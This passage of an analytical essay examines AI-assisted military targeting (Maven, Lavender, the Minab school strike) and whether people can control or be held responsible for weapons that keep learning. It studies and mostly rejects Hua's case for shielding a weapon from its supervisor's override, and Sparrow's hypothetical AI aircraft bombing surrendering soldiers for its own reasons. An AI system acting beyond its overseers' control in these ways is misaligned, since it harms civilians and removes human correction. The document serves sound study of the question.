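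The Pentagon had not published its own findings when O'Connor's article appeared on 26 November. Investigators had submitted them to Central Command in April. KEYT reported that an official told CNN the delay was due to a need to examine failures that went back years. In October, Bloomberg reported that senior officials planned to hold the report until after the midterm elections on 3 November. Most of what the public knows about Maven's role therefore comes from anonymous officials, some of whom may have an interest in blaming the software or protecting it.

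### A thousand targets in a day

A rate of 1,000 targets in a day averages one every 86 seconds. That is the interval between targets, not the time people had to review each one. If 50 reviewers work in parallel around the clock, each can spend 72 minutes on a target and the group will still get through 1,000 in a day. The interval would limit review time only if every target had to pass through one person, such as a commander who insisted on approving each strike that day.

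Reviewers may also have started reviewing targets before the war, since a military can prepare lists of them in advance. American forces struck more than 13,000 targets in 38 days, averaging about 320 a day after the first day. That pace fits this explanation, but a military might also open a war with its heaviest strikes for other reasons.

Bloomberg reported that Maven cut the work of building and vetting target lists from hours to minutes, which is better evidence of hurried reviews. It still does not show how long people spent checking, because the time saved includes work that the software did for them. A program that sorts through intelligence in a minute instead of three hours could leave an analyst more time to examine each result. But Central Command seems to have used much of the time saved to strike more targets. Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, a former American official,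 told O'Connor that operators had an "exceedingly small" window to review the intelligence.

The 20-second figure for Lavender is different because it is a direct estimate of how long each review took. If it is accurate, no officer had time to do much more than glance at a name, however many officers were working in parallel.

In the school strike, the information available mattered more than the time spent reviewing it. A reviewer could have spent an hour on the old record and still approved the strike, while a 2018 satellite image showing a football pitch and playground markings might have raised doubts within minutes. Officers are expected to update older targeting data with newer imagery, according to Oman Observer's *U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says*. It isn't clear whether anyone asked for such a check.

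Speed also makes a given error rate more dangerous by leaving less time to find the cause of one mistake before the next. Suppose a review process lets through one wrong target in 1,000. An army that strikes 100 targets a day makes such a mistake every ten days on average, but if it strikes 1,000 a day, it makes one every day. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that AI which copies existing military tasks can speed up errors that come from unchecked assumptions. He thinks the biggest risk is that nobody checks the results afterwards.

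Supporters of Maven argue that it makes targeting more accurate and reduces harm to civilians. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) finds no evidence for this. A rise in deaths after the military adopted AI doesn't prove that the software caused it, because the number and kind of strikes may also have changed. But without systematically checking what strikes hit, the military can't show that the software helped either.

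### Does the software learn from earlier strikes?

No public evidence shows that Lavender or Maven is retrained on the results of strikes. According to Erfan, Palantir added a function to Maven after Minab that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags "inconsistencies and inaccuracies that human review missed". People designed this function in response to a failure, so it does not show that Maven learns from strike data. It might help reviewers if it draws on fresh sources, such as recent satellite images or public maps. If it only compares old records with each other, a check that flags nothing could make reviewers more confident in a wrong target.

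Retraining the software would be a natural next step, since every strike produces new data. It would then be a learning system, even though a person approved every target. Engineers might train it on the reviewers' own decisions, counting each approval as a correct answer and each rejection as a mistake. In the Lavender example, with ten errors in every 100 names, a careful officer would correct all ten. An officer who checked only that targets were male would correct one and label nine wrongly marked men as militants. The next version would learn to propose more people like them, so careless approvals would damage future lists as well as the current one. The officers might not know that they were training the program.

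Retraining can also make a reviewer's experience out of date. Suppose an analyst has learned over several months that a program often mistakes farm sheds for missile stores, and so always checks sheds carefully. A new version gets the sheds right but starts to mark schools with high walls as barracks. It may make fewer mistakes overall, but the analyst is still looking for the old ones. Telling the analyst only that the new version is "more accurate" would not help much, because the analyst needs to know which kinds of target it now classifies differently.

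This is easier for software at a headquarters than for a drone in flight. Engineers can run the old and new versions on the same 1,000 sites and show reviewers every site whose ranking has changed. They would need to do this for each component that affects the list, including those from other companies. During the Iran war, Maven worked with Claude, a language model made by Anthropic. According to The New York Times (2026), Claude helps to identify points of interest but does not directly create targets. If the Pentagon replaced Claude with a newer model, Maven's proposals could change even if Palantir had not altered its own code.

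## Can people control a weapon that keeps learning?

When engineers replace a program at a headquarters, they can show its users what has changed. A munition that learns from flight to flight may give people no such opportunity, and some critics conclude that nobody can control it. Their argument has three steps:

1. To control a weapon, people must be able to foresee its effects.
2. If a weapon goes on learning in the field, nobody can foresee its effects.
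3. So nobody can have meaningful control over such a weapon.

### Two versions of the argument

Hua describes, and rejects, a legal version of this argument. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I requires armed forces to take "constant care" to spare civilians. The legal scholar David Akerson argues that a force can no longer exercise this care when a machine replaces human input. Learning seems to make the problem worse. Even the developers may find it hard to predict how the weapon will eventually behave, and a commander who can't tell what it will do to the people near it can hardly take care to spare them.

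*The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (2024), by Mariarosaria Taddeo of the Oxford Internet Institute, builds an ethical argument around the autonomy and learning abilities of AI. In an interview published under the same title (Taddeo and Sutcliffe, 2025), Taddeo says that AI systems can learn behaviour that neither the designer nor the user intended. *A Comparative Analysis of the Definitions of Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Taddeo and Blanchard, 2022) traces both unpredictability and loss of control to "adaptability", a system's ability to change its own rules of operation through experience. Adaptability also makes these weapons useful in fast, complex fighting, so an army cannot easily keep the benefit and drop the risk. The article quotes a 2016 French government paper, which expected lethal autonomous weapons to need self-learning because nobody could program every battlefield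 situation in advance. The French paper concluded that such a weapon would "therefore be unpredictable".

Taddeo and Blanchard think that even when a weapon picks its own targets, people can still control it by deciding where to deploy it and which tasks to give it. The case against learning weapons therefore rests on unpredictability rather than autonomy alone. The political philosopher Alex Leveringhaus also comes to focus on unpredictability, after finding that some other ethical arguments fail to distinguish autonomous weapons from established ones.

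### What does a commander have to foresee?

The first step is too strong if it means that people must foresee each strike. Someone who launches a Harpy doesn't know which radar it will hit, or whether it will find one, even though the Harpy is not known to learn. By that standard, people have never controlled the Harpy, which dates from the early 1990s.

The kind of surprise a weapon may produce matters. Taddeo, Ziosi and colleagues (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence for National Security*, define predictability as how well one can answer the question "what will an AI system do?", and they count unexpected correct results as well as unexpected mistakes. By this definition, a munition that unexpectedly spares a bus full of children is as unpredictable as one that unexpectedly hits it, although only hitting the bus is a failure of care for civilians.

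Hua therefore prefers a test proposed by Alan Schuller, another legal scholar, which asks whether people can reasonably predict that the weapon will comply with IHL. The weapon may still be unpredictable in other ways, such as the route it takes. Schuller does not require near-certainty or human approval of each strike. Hua would add a duty to do better than "reasonable" where feasible, by programming the weapon to choose the course of action most likely to comply. A committee that reviewed NATO's bombing of Yugoslavia called the duty to do everything feasible "high but not absolute". Hua argues that more is feasible for a machine than for a soldier under the pressure of battle.

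Hua also argues that human control can make things worse. Suppose a learning weapon plans to strike target X, which would kill ten civilians. A supervisor finds the choice strange and switches to target Y, which looks more lawful but would kill more than ten people. (The article has "less than ten", presumably by mistake, since the example works only if Y kills more.) Hua concludes that constant care would here require an army to insulate the weapon from its supervisor.

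But the example assumes that the machine's estimate is right. At the time, the supervisor knows only that the weapon has picked an odd target, which might be an excellent choice or a fault. To justify removing the override, an army would need a long record showing that the weapon's estimates were more accurate than its supervisors'. Such a record is hard to build for a weapon that keeps changing, because most of the results come from earlier versions.

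### Where the unpredictability comes from

People cannot predict munition B, the imaginary drone whose recogniser changes after every sortie, because they do not know what it will encounter, or in what order. Its update rule is ordinary arithmetic, so two copies that start with the same weights and receive the same pictures and labels in the same order end up with the same weights. The view Hua quotes, that machine learning systems are "by definition, unpredictable" because they constantly adapt, is therefore not quite right.

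The order can matter a great deal. Take two copies of B with the factory weights of 0.8 for a barrel, 0.1 for a boxy body and 0 for a red cross, and a step size of 0.5. Each copy learns from one army lorry, correctly labelled as a target, and one ambulance, correctly labelled as not a target:

| | Lorry's score afterwards | Ambulance's score afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Lorry first, then ambulance | 0.275 | 0 |
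| Ambulance first, then lorry | 0.525 | 0.475 |

Both copies learned from the same two vehicles, with perfect labels. Anything that scores above 0.5 counts as a military target, so the first copy ignores army lorries and the second attacks them. The second also comes close to attacking ambulances.

This supports only a weaker form of the second step. Simulated campaigns might still let testers predict reasonably well that B will comply with the law, even if nobody can predict its exact weights. People can predict how a learning system will behave only if someone keeps supplying new evidence about it, and nobody is doing that for B.

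The philosopher Seumas Miller (2025) cites Taddeo's book for the idea that a self-learning weapon might be too unpredictable for meaningful human control, and replies that control is a matter of degree. Unpredictability reduces control but does not necessarily end it, so Miller asks whether the remaining control is morally acceptable. The answer depends on factors including the size of the warhead, the weapon's range, the quality of its sensor data, how near civilians are and whether the weapon can learn during a mission. A weapon that cannot learn during a mission may be only slightly unpredictable.

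Munition B would pass this last test because it learns only between flights, but nobody has examined the weights it flies with. Stopping a weapon from learning in flight is useful mainly if people check it before the next launch.

Miller adds, more tentatively, that the stakes of the war, such as Ukraine's survival, may matter. High stakes could justify taking a greater risk, but they don't give an army more control over B. In the same article, Miller would still prohibit weapons with the human out of the loop and allow only some of those with a human in or on the loop.

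### Limiting what the weapon can do

People can also control a weapon without predicting its choices, for example by stopping it, so the third step does not follow directly from the first two. For Taddeo, the key question is whether people can unplug a system "in a timely and effective way" when they realise that it is making a mistake. This takes the same training, time and authority that any supervisor of a weapon needs. An operator watching clear video might well stop B from diving at an ambulance, however unpredictable its weights are, but could not do so if jamming cut the link.

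Another way to control a learning weapon is to limit it in advance so that even the worst it can do is tolerable. Blanchard, Novelli and colleagues point out in *A Risk-Based Regulatory Approach to Autonomous Weapon Systems* that an AI system's unpredictability always has limits, because its hardware and software determine what it can do. A drone with a small warhead and fuel for ten minutes cannot destroy a town, whatever it has learned. The paper also mentions limits on how long a weapon operates, remote shut-off, and geofencing, which confines it to a set area.

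International law already treats containment as important. Hua cites the International Court of Justice's 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons, in which the court stressed that nobody can contain their destructive power "in either space or time". Although the physics of a nuclear explosion is fairly predictable, the court was concerned that people could not confine its effects.

Suppose B may fly only over a fenced tank park, for ten minutes, and a reconnaissance drone has just shown that the park contains nothing but tanks. Even if B's recogniser were badly wrong, B would hit either a tank or nothing of importance. Its commander has good control over the effects without knowing which tank it will hit. That control depends on everything within B's reach being a lawful target, on this staying true for the ten minutes, and on B's learning being unable to change the limits on where it flies.

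Few battlefields are this simple. Miller's example of a favourable place is a trench line that civilians left long ago, but ambulances still drive there to collect the wounded, and the law protects them too. If B has learned to treat ambulances as targets, as it can after encountering a single army lorry, limits on area and time won't protect them, because they are inside the area at the permitted time.

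Restricting B to certain types of target, such as military vehicles, works only if a part of the weapon that does not learn enforces the limit. For example, a fixed receiver could allow an attack only on an object that emits a known military radar signal. Otherwise, B's recogniser determines what counts as a military vehicle. As the recogniser learns, the set of objects that the commander's order permits B to attack grows to include ambulances, even though the wording of the order stays the same.

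Limits on the amount of harm have a similar weakness. Each B carries one warhead, so one flight can do only a fairly small amount of harm. This may help a commander judge proportionality, but it does not satisfy the rule of distinction, which forbids aiming at an ambulance even if only one is in danger. And if the launch site passes a bad update to the next 100 munitions, each can stay within its own limit while the fleet destroys dozens of ambulances. If people examined the weights after every ten flights, they would have a chance to catch any bad update before it affected more than ten flights.

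These cases support a position between banning all learning weapons and leaving their use entirely to the user. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) argues that distinction limits when, where and how armies may use autonomous weapons, but cannot justify a blanket ban on existing or near-future ones. *Reliability Standards for Autonomous Weapons* adds that judging a weapon's reliability requires considering who is using it and in what setting. B could be acceptable over the tank park but not over the trench. But its users must correctly judge which kind of place they are looking at, and that judgment must remain correct for as long as B is in the air.

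### Is autonomous control a form of human control?

Another reply is that the machine never takes control away from people. A 2018 post on the Humanitarian Law & Policy blog of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which does not represent the organisation's official policy, argues that "autonomous control is human control". In its view, people write the software, so a weapon that follows it carries out a process that people defined. The choice is therefore between a human decision made during the attack and one made earlier and stored as code. The post applies this to learning too, because people also write the instructions by which a weapon learns. Israel made a similar argument at the CCW in 2018, saying that "Humans are always those who decide, and LAWS are decided upon" (quoted by Taddeo and Blanchard).

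For munition A, which has the same recogniser as B but never updates it, this is mostly true. Although nobody wrote A's weights by hand, people chose the training pictures, labelled them, set the threshold of 0.5, tested the finished recogniser and decided to field it. If A attacks a tank, it applies a standard that people examined beforehand.

The claim is much weaker for B. People wrote the update rule and decided what the launch-site computer should count as a success, but what B treats as a target this week also depends on which roads it flew over last week. It depends partly on the enemy too, who can mislead it, such as with the orange panels on dummy tanks. If helping to shape a weapon's decision process is enough for control, the enemy has some control over B.

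A commenter on the ICRC post made a related objection, doubting that programmers could anticipate what a machine might learn. The reply accepted that developers would have to limit the behaviour a weapon can learn and verify that nothing undesirable could result. That concedes a lot, because humans would then control the weapon through those limits and checks, and B has neither. The post itself says that meaningful control requires whatever measures will ensure that an operation follows the commander's intent and the law, so having written the code is not enough.

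An example from the philosophers Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, helps to separate responsibility from control. Someone who knowingly settles an important matter by tossing a coin has to answer for the result, even though they have no control over how the coin lands. The people who launch B may likewise have to answer for what it does without controlling it.

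### Tracking: does the weapon respond to the right things?

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven offer a more demanding account of control, with two necessary conditions. They adapt it from a theory of moral responsibility by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. In that theory, the process that leads a person to act must respond to reasons, and it must be the person's own. A man whose phobia keeps him indoors while a neighbour needs rescuing fails the first condition, because even if he sees why he should go out, his behaviour doesn't respond to that reason. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat a weapon as part of the process through which people act, and apply both conditions to the whole process.

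Their first condition, tracking, requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the relevant people and to the relevant facts around it. A good record isn't enough, because a system can be right by luck. Devitt's *Normative Epistemology for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2021) gives the example of a soldier in a tank whose video feed shows civilians in front of a building. An enemy has faked the video, but by coincidence there are civilians there. The soldier's belief is true and reasonable, but it doesn't track the facts, because the video would have shown civilians even if none had been there.

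Machines can fail in the same way. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a program that was trained to tell photographs of wolves from those of huskies. Most of the wolf pictures had snow in the background, and the program learned to detect the snow, so it would have called a husky in the snow a wolf. A test for tracking therefore has to check what the system would do if the facts were different.

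Munition A has a fault of this kind. It gives an ordinary ambulance a score of 0.1 and does not attack it. But the weight for a red cross is zero, so A spares ambulances only because they have no barrel. If the recogniser classified a ladder on an ambulance's roof as a barrel, the ambulance would score 0.9 and A would attack. A fixed weapon can therefore fail the tracking condition. A's advantage is that its fault stays the same. Testers who show it an ambulance with a ladder will discover the fault, and their finding will still be true next month.

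Munition B can track some facts better than munition A. If the enemy starts moving troops in army lorries, the commander has a reason to attack the lorries. Unlike A, B can learn to respond to that reason.

Now suppose the enemy's army abandons its lorries and aid agencies start using them to carry food. The commander has a strong reason to spare them. A still does, because it never attacked lorries. B, which has learned from one army lorry, scores the first aid lorry at 0.55 and destroys it, and the launch-site computer records a successful strike on a valid target. The update raises the weight for a boxy body from 0.55 to 0.775, so the next aid lorry gets an even higher score. B learns from what the computer records as a success, which no longer matches what the commander has reason to attack.

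An operator can sometimes compensate for this failure. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven apply the tracking condition to the people and interfaces as well as the machine. If an operator selects every target from clear video, B and its operator together may respond to the arrival of the aid agencies even though B alone does not. If the operator sees only a box labelled "military vehicle", the two together do no better than B alone.

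### Tracing: does anyone understand what it does?

The second condition, tracing, requires that the system's behaviour can be traced back to at least one person among those who design or use it. This person must understand, or be in a position to understand, what the system can do and what effects it may have. They must also understand that others may justly hold them responsible for those effects. Similarly, a drunk driver may be unable to control the car at the moment of a crash, but their responsibility traces back to the decision to drink before driving.

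The condition is fairly easy to meet with munition A. A test officer can study how the recogniser behaves in snow or at dusk and teach this to commanders, who then decide where to use the munition. What one crew learns about A also applies to every other copy. The Future of Life Institute's *Who's to Blame (Part 5)* compares this with the M777 howitzer, since a soldier trained on one can operate any other. Weapons that learn are not interchangeable in this way, so a crew that moves from one launch site to another may find that the B munitions there have learned to attack different things.

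An engineer who understands B's learning process might know enough to meet the condition for everyone. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven ask for knowledge of the *possible* effects, so the engineer wouldn't need to know today's weights. Someone who had simulated thousands of campaigns might know the range of things B could turn into. But the two philosophers also insist that tracing should do more than find someone to blame, and that people along the chain must be able and motivated to prevent harm before it happens. An engineer at a distant factory can do this only if they can ground B or give the crew a warning they can use.

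Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven cite a list by Dan Saxon, a former war crimes prosecutor, of what a general should consider before deploying an autonomous weapon, including whether it can comply with the law in the particular battlespace and whether the enemy could tamper with its software. Much of the answer for A can come from a manual, but both answers for B may change after every update. This is why Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven doubt the argument, which they attribute to the legal scholar Mark Roorda, that following NATO's existing targeting procedures would be enough. Commanders could assess a weapon as a procedure requires and still not understand it.

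Tracing can fail even when all the necessary knowledge exists. Suppose the programmers know a weapon's limits well but assume that commanders will handle the moral decisions. The commanders accept that responsibility but overestimate the weapon. No one has both the understanding and the sense of responsibility, so on this account the weapon is outside meaningful human control. A weapon that doesn't keep learning can have this problem too, as the Patriot did in 2003.

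### Objections to the two conditions

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven do not specify whose reasons a weapon should track. They accept that a commander who deliberately uses a crude weapon for an unlawful attack can have meaningful control over it, because it does what the commander wants, but they add that control is necessary and not sufficient for a weapon to be morally acceptable. This seems right, since few people would want such a commander to be able to plead a lack of control. It fits less well with their view that self-driving cars should follow society's traffic rules rather than a driver's interpretation of them. If a car should track the public's reasons, it is not obvious why a weapon may track a criminal's. A state that wants to use the tracking condition as a standard would have to decide for itself whose reasons count, most naturally by using the law of armed conflict as the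 reference point.

Miller's work raises the deeper worry that machines cannot respond to moral reasons at all. They can only follow stand-ins that a sensor can measure, such as "shoot only at figures carrying weapons and wearing light blue uniforms, with nobody else close by". A learning weapon may get better at following its stand-ins without learning morality, and Miller doubts that anyone will find stand-ins that reliably match moral properties. A defender of the tracking condition can answer that the weapon need not grasp the reasons, as long as its behaviour changes when the reasons change. This answer is convincing where a simple stand-in works, such as a radar signal for an air defence site far from any town. It is much less convincing for proportionality, because no sensor can measure the military advantage of an attack.

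The conditions also set no threshold for reliability. No recogniser would give the right answer in every imaginable situation, and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say only that people should set a reasonable level of reliability for each purpose. The 3,000 clean tests could provide such a level for A, at least in conditions like those of the tests. For B, someone would have to decide how reliable the recogniser must be at launch and how far it may drift before a person has to look at it again.

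## Does learning leave no one morally responsible?

Suppose nobody makes that decision, and munition B, which has learned to attack army lorries, destroys one that an aid agency has taken over, killing the driver. The engineers' update rule worked as they intended, the crew followed their orders, and the commander did not know that B had begun to treat lorries as targets. If no person deserves blame for the driver's death, there is a responsibility gap. Matthias (2004) introduced the term in *The responsibility gap* to describe what happens when machines learn.

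### How the maker loses control

Matthias holds that a person deserves blame for a result only if they knew the relevant facts and could have chosen to act differently. These conditions usually settle who is to blame when a machine causes harm. The operator knows from the manual what the machine will do, and is therefore in control of it. Someone who burns down their house with a candle is at fault, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is to blame. Occasionally nobody is to blame, as when a Mars rover falls into a hole while a technician steers it through a sandstorm with radio signals that take 20 minutes to arrive.

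Matthias then imagines a rover that learns. It records what each stretch of ground looks like and how hard it was to cross, and uses these records to choose its route. This rover also falls into a hole. The operator did not send it there, and the programmer can argue that the method was sound and that the rover relied on pictures it took after landing.

On this account, makers lose control in stages. A programmer who writes every instruction can inspect, explain and correct each one, so every error is the programmer's. Nobody can tell what a neural network has learned by reading its weights, but people can still test it once training is over. Munition A, which has B's original recogniser and never updates it, is at this stage. Tests are not enough for a machine that keeps learning in use, because what they measured keeps changing. A machine that learns by trial and error also has to make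 errors, so its maker must allow them. The control that the maker loses passes to the machine's surroundings, not to another person. In B's case, those surroundings are the roads it flies over and the vehicles on them.

Matthias is right that makers cannot predict everything a learning machine will do, but he concludes too quickly that they cannot control it. In another of the article's examples, a lift that learns the traffic patterns of an office tower leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and the missed meeting costs a lot of money. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, but could have added a fixed rule that the lift answers every call within five minutes, whatever it has learned. Similarly, B's makers couldn't know which lorry it would hit, but they could foresee that a drone which counts every impact as a success might learn to attack the wrong things,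 so whoever decided to allow such errors can be held responsible for that decision.

Matthias grants that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts without a proper warning, but adds that there may be no safer system to choose and that giving up learning machines altogether is "not a realistic option". This argument is much less convincing for B, because an army could field A instead, or retrain B between missions and test each new version. Both choices have military disadvantages, but an army that rejects them has chosen to take the risk.

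### A weapon that attacks surrendering soldiers

*Killer Robots* (Sparrow 2007) applied the argument to war. In its central case, an aircraft run by advanced AI bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and made clear that they want to surrender. The aircraft has not malfunctioned. It understands the situation and has reasons for the attack, perhaps that guarding prisoners would take too many resources, or that it wants revenge for the destruction of other robots. A human pilot who did this would be committing a war crime.

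Sparrow holds that a war can be just only if someone can be held responsible for the deaths in it. He argues that armies owe their enemies at least this much, and that grieving relatives are entitled to know who was responsible and why. Accidents will sometimes happen for which nobody is responsible, but in his view it is unethical to use a weapon that typically kills in a way that leaves nobody responsible.

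The programmers deserve blame if they were negligent, but if they warned the buyers that the weapon might attack the wrong targets, the buyers took on that risk. A weapon that learns may also act on its experience as much as on its original program. Sparrow compares blaming the programmers for its actions to blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

Sparrow accepts that an officer who fires artillery must answer for shells that land in the wrong place, and would treat existing autonomous weapons the same way. But he argues that if a machine really chooses its own targets, the officer's orders influence what it does without determining it, so at some point blaming the officer becomes unfair.

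The remaining candidate for responsibility is the machine itself. In *On the moral responsibility of military robots*, Hellström (2012) treats the ability to learn as decisive for whether people assign responsibility to a robot. Sparrow doubts that this would make sense, because holding someone responsible involves being able to punish them, and to be punished a robot would have to suffer in a way that could move us to pity. Such a robot would be a moral person, so sending it to war in place of a soldier would still put a moral person in danger.

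Sparrow compares such machines to child soldiers, who are too independent for adults to control fully but too young to bear responsibility themselves. Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, draw the opposite lesson. Joseph Kony, whose Lord's Resistance Army abducted and armed children, is responsible for the killings they carried out. Anyone who gives a dangerous tool to someone unfit to use it is negligent, even if they can't predict what will happen. This reply is strong when the adult knows that the child is unfit. But B's commander may have a certificate showing that B passed all 3,000 of its tests, and not know that it describes an earlier version.

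Sparrow's argument is mainly about autonomy, and the machine in Sparrow's example is far more advanced than B, which only adds up weights. By Sparrow's standard, B is probably still comparable to artillery. But that comparison depends on gunners knowing roughly how far their shells stray. An officer who knows that one shell in 50 lands more than 100 metres off target can decide whether to fire near a village. Nobody has a comparable figure for B after its first update. Learning can therefore undermine the case for blaming the officer even if the weapon makes no choices in Sparrow's sense.

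Sparrow thinks that requiring a person to approve each attack would avoid the problem for a while, but that armies will be under pressure to drop the requirement because it slows them down. Approval may not be enough anyway. A pilot who fires because an AI system has marked an aircraft as hostile relies on the system's judgment, so someone still has to answer for that judgment. The same is true if B's operator sees only a box labelled "military vehicle", even though B is then a semi-autonomous weapon.

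### Blaming whoever launched it

*The Accountability Horizon* (2026) contrasts "fatalists", who think that nothing can close the gap, with "deflationists", who think that existing institutions can cope with it. In *The Start Button Problem*, Calderonio (2025) argues for a smaller gap, using the example of a factory that builds cars without human help once someone presses a start button. One day a part is missing. Instead of stopping, the robots make a substitute from other parts, and the finished car differs from the design. Calderonio argues that the robots carried out a program that allowed them to adapt, and did not decide to do this.

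Calderonio accepts that Sparrow's comparison with parents probably still fits programmers, but denies that it fits the people who use a machine. A machine always needs someone to activate it, unlike children, who grow up and act without their parents. The commander in Sparrow's article could have left the weapon off, and could foresee that it might make mistakes when acting by itself. Pressing the button was the last relevant human decision, so the commander can deserve blame.

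The harm would not have happened without the launch, but that alone proves little, since the aid driver would also have survived if the agency had kept the lorry at home. The commander differs from the agency because he or she knowingly put other people at risk. Miller bases responsibility on this, arguing that leaders who knew, or should have known, that a weapon's effects were unpredictable and deployed it anyway are morally responsible for the unjust harm it does. Designers, manufacturers and operators who had the same information share that responsibility.

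This works well for A. The 3,000 clean tests give its commander a likely upper limit on the risk to civilian objects, and the commander can weigh that risk against the value of the target. Snow or new enemy vehicles may make that limit out of date, but a commander can often notice such changes.

B's commander may be unable to judge how large a risk they are taking. Suppose the commander believes that a sortie has a 1 in 1,000 chance of hitting a civilian vehicle, and launches B to stop a rocket attack on a town. That may be a reasonable risk to take. But last night's update raised the true chance to 1 in 10, and the drone looks no different, so the commander has taken a much larger risk than they realised. Calderonio makes a concession that applies here, that it "may be too much" to put all the responsibility on the person who pressed the button when the factory adapts in a harmful way that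 they could neither foresee nor control.

If the commander knows that nobody has tested the current weights, launching B near civilians is reckless. If the commander relied in good faith on an old certificate, the blame falls on those who let B keep flying under it, who knew the weights would change because they had switched the learning on. So learning usually shifts the blame to someone else rather than removing it. But it makes it hard to say how much blame anyone deserves, because we normally judge a reckless person partly by the size of the risk they knew they were taking, and nobody has an estimate of the risk of launching B.

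### Accepting blame in advance

People might also close the gap by accepting responsibility before anything goes wrong, which Taddeo and Blanchard call a "moral gambit". The people who design, build or deploy an autonomous weapon do what they can to limit its unpredictable behaviour, recognise that some will remain, and personally accept responsibility for whatever the weapon does. They must do this freely, so a superior cannot order an officer to make the gambit, and an officer does not make it simply by holding a rank.

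Taddeo and Blanchard allow the gambit only for weapons that are not meant to kill. With a lethal weapon, they argue, the officer would be gambling with other people's lives. Civilians are immune from attack, and even soldiers who have given up their right not to be killed have not agreed to die because of something nobody intended. So they would not accept the gambit as a way to close the gap for B.

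Critics could reply that every commander gambles with other people's lives. A more basic problem is that accepting blame is different from deserving it. A mother who confesses to her son's burglary has accepted the blame, but she is still innocent. An officer who makes the gambit differs from her because the officer did launch the weapon. But then the officer deserves blame for launching it despite the risk, and the earlier acceptance of blame is mostly evidence that the officer knew about that risk.

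Accepting responsibility may also have few consequences for an officer. In August 2021, an American drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians, seven of them children. The Pentagon called it a tragic mistake and punished nobody. An officer who expects similar treatment has less reason to think hard before making the gambit.

The gambit adds little for A, whose risks an officer can largely know. It would be more useful for B, but harder to make properly. An officer who reads a test report on Monday and accepts responsibility for B may be launching a very different drone by Friday. The officer would need new test results after every update and would have to renew the gambit each time. But testing every update before the next launch would change B from an online learner into a weapon that people retrain between missions, and its risks would be much easier to know.

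### Sharing the responsibility

Perhaps several people can bear the blame together. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026) lists the many stages at which people shape an AI system, including design, data, training, testing and use, and describes the gap as a case where the blame can't rightly be placed on any single stage. *The Accountability Horizon* cites evidence that laypeople already spread responsibility across networks of people and AI systems, although this doesn't prove that they do so fairly.

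Miller uses the example of a drone strike to explain shared responsibility. A soldier reports a man who seems to be burying a bomb. A drone crew studies close-up video and concludes that he is burying one, the commander gives the order, and the operator fires. Each person is responsible for their own part and, jointly with the others, for the man's death. They are jointly responsible because each acted intentionally, believing that together they would achieve an aim they all shared.

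Miller's account fits A fairly well. A's engineers, testers and crew all aim to destroy military targets, and they can find out what the others have done. The account does not fit everyone who contributed to B's attack on the aid lorry. B learned to attack lorries last week, when another crew flew it over a road where it hit an army lorry. That crew may not have known that its flight would train anything. The enemy soldiers who drove the army lorry also contributed, and they did not share the crew's aim. Miller's account therefore covers the people who set up the learning process but not everyone whose actions shaped what B learned.

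Miller also suggests that institutions can close gaps by redesigning people's roles. An army could give one officer the duty to examine B's weights after every ten flights and the power to ground it. If B then learned to attack aid lorries and the officer had failed to check, there would be someone to blame. The role could also fill what *Crisis Governance at the Joints* calls an active responsibility gap, in which nobody is sufficiently aware, capable or motivated to prevent the harm. But without time and suitable test pictures, the officer could not carry out the duty and would be a moral crumple zone, absorbing blame for a system they could not control. A also needs much of this work before it is fielded, but B needs it for as long as it flies.

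Oxford Political Review's *Who Is to Blame for the Doings of the Death Machine?* argues that responsibility belongs with the politicians and generals who put autonomous weapons into use. It cites as precedent a claims commission that examined the 1998 to 2000 war between Eritrea and Ethiopia and awarded Ethiopia US$1.5 million for deaths and injuries from landmines. No person decided when each mine would explode, but the commission still held Eritrea responsible, based on its laying of the mines and its duties after the war.

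A state that chooses to let a weapon learn can reasonably be expected to pay compensation for the resulting harm, so holding the state responsible works about equally well for A and B. The driver's family might receive money and an explanation. But a state can pay even when no one has done wrong, so this reply leaves open whether any person deserves blame.

### Harms that are nobody's fault

Perhaps no one has to be morally responsible. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies*, a handbook chapter, argues that autonomous systems need not create a responsibility gap, and that a gap is not necessarily a problem. Simpson and Müller work out when a gap could be unproblematic for killings in war.

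They start with the example of a bridge. Regulators might require it to carry five-ton vehicles and last 100 years. If a seven-ton truck brings it down, the driver is to blame. If it falls because the builder put too much sand in the concrete, the builder is to blame, and probably the inspector too. But if a once-in-300-years flood destroys a properly built bridge, the deaths may be nobody's fault, because making the bridge strong enough to survive would have used money that could do more good elsewhere.

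Simpson and Müller apply the same idea to weapons. Regulators would set a required level of reliability, engineers would build to it, and commanders would stay within the approved conditions of use. Anyone who failed to do their part would be to blame for the resulting deaths. But even if everyone did their part, a weapon might wrongly attack, say, one civilian for every 100 combatants, and nobody would be to blame for those deaths. Somebody might still owe compensation, as a drug company may when a worthwhile medicine has a rare side effect.

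They require that the weapon expose civilians to less risk than an all-human force would, and that the risk be as low as is technically feasible. They compare the weapon to a dam above a valley that often floods. The dam might burst, which is a new danger, but the villagers are better off if they are less likely to drown than before.

Matthias had already rejected statistical reliability as an answer, because even if 97 percent of lifts run almost perfectly, that is no guarantee against errors in the rest. But nobody can guarantee that a bridge will never fall either, and we don't blame the engineer for every collapse. Sparrow could object that accidents are supposed to be exceptions, whereas Simpson and Müller would plan for a steady rate of them. But that objection would also apply to human armies, which kill civilians by mistake at a fairly steady rate.

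The comparison with a human force has to include how often the weapons attack. Suppose human soldiers wrongly kill two civilians for every 100 combatants they attack, and robots kill only one. If robots make attacks so easy that an army attacks 300 combatants instead of 100, three civilians die instead of two. The robots would then fail the condition on civilian risk, even though they kill half as many civilians per attack. Simpson and Müller acknowledge a related worry, that such weapons could make states too willing to go to war.

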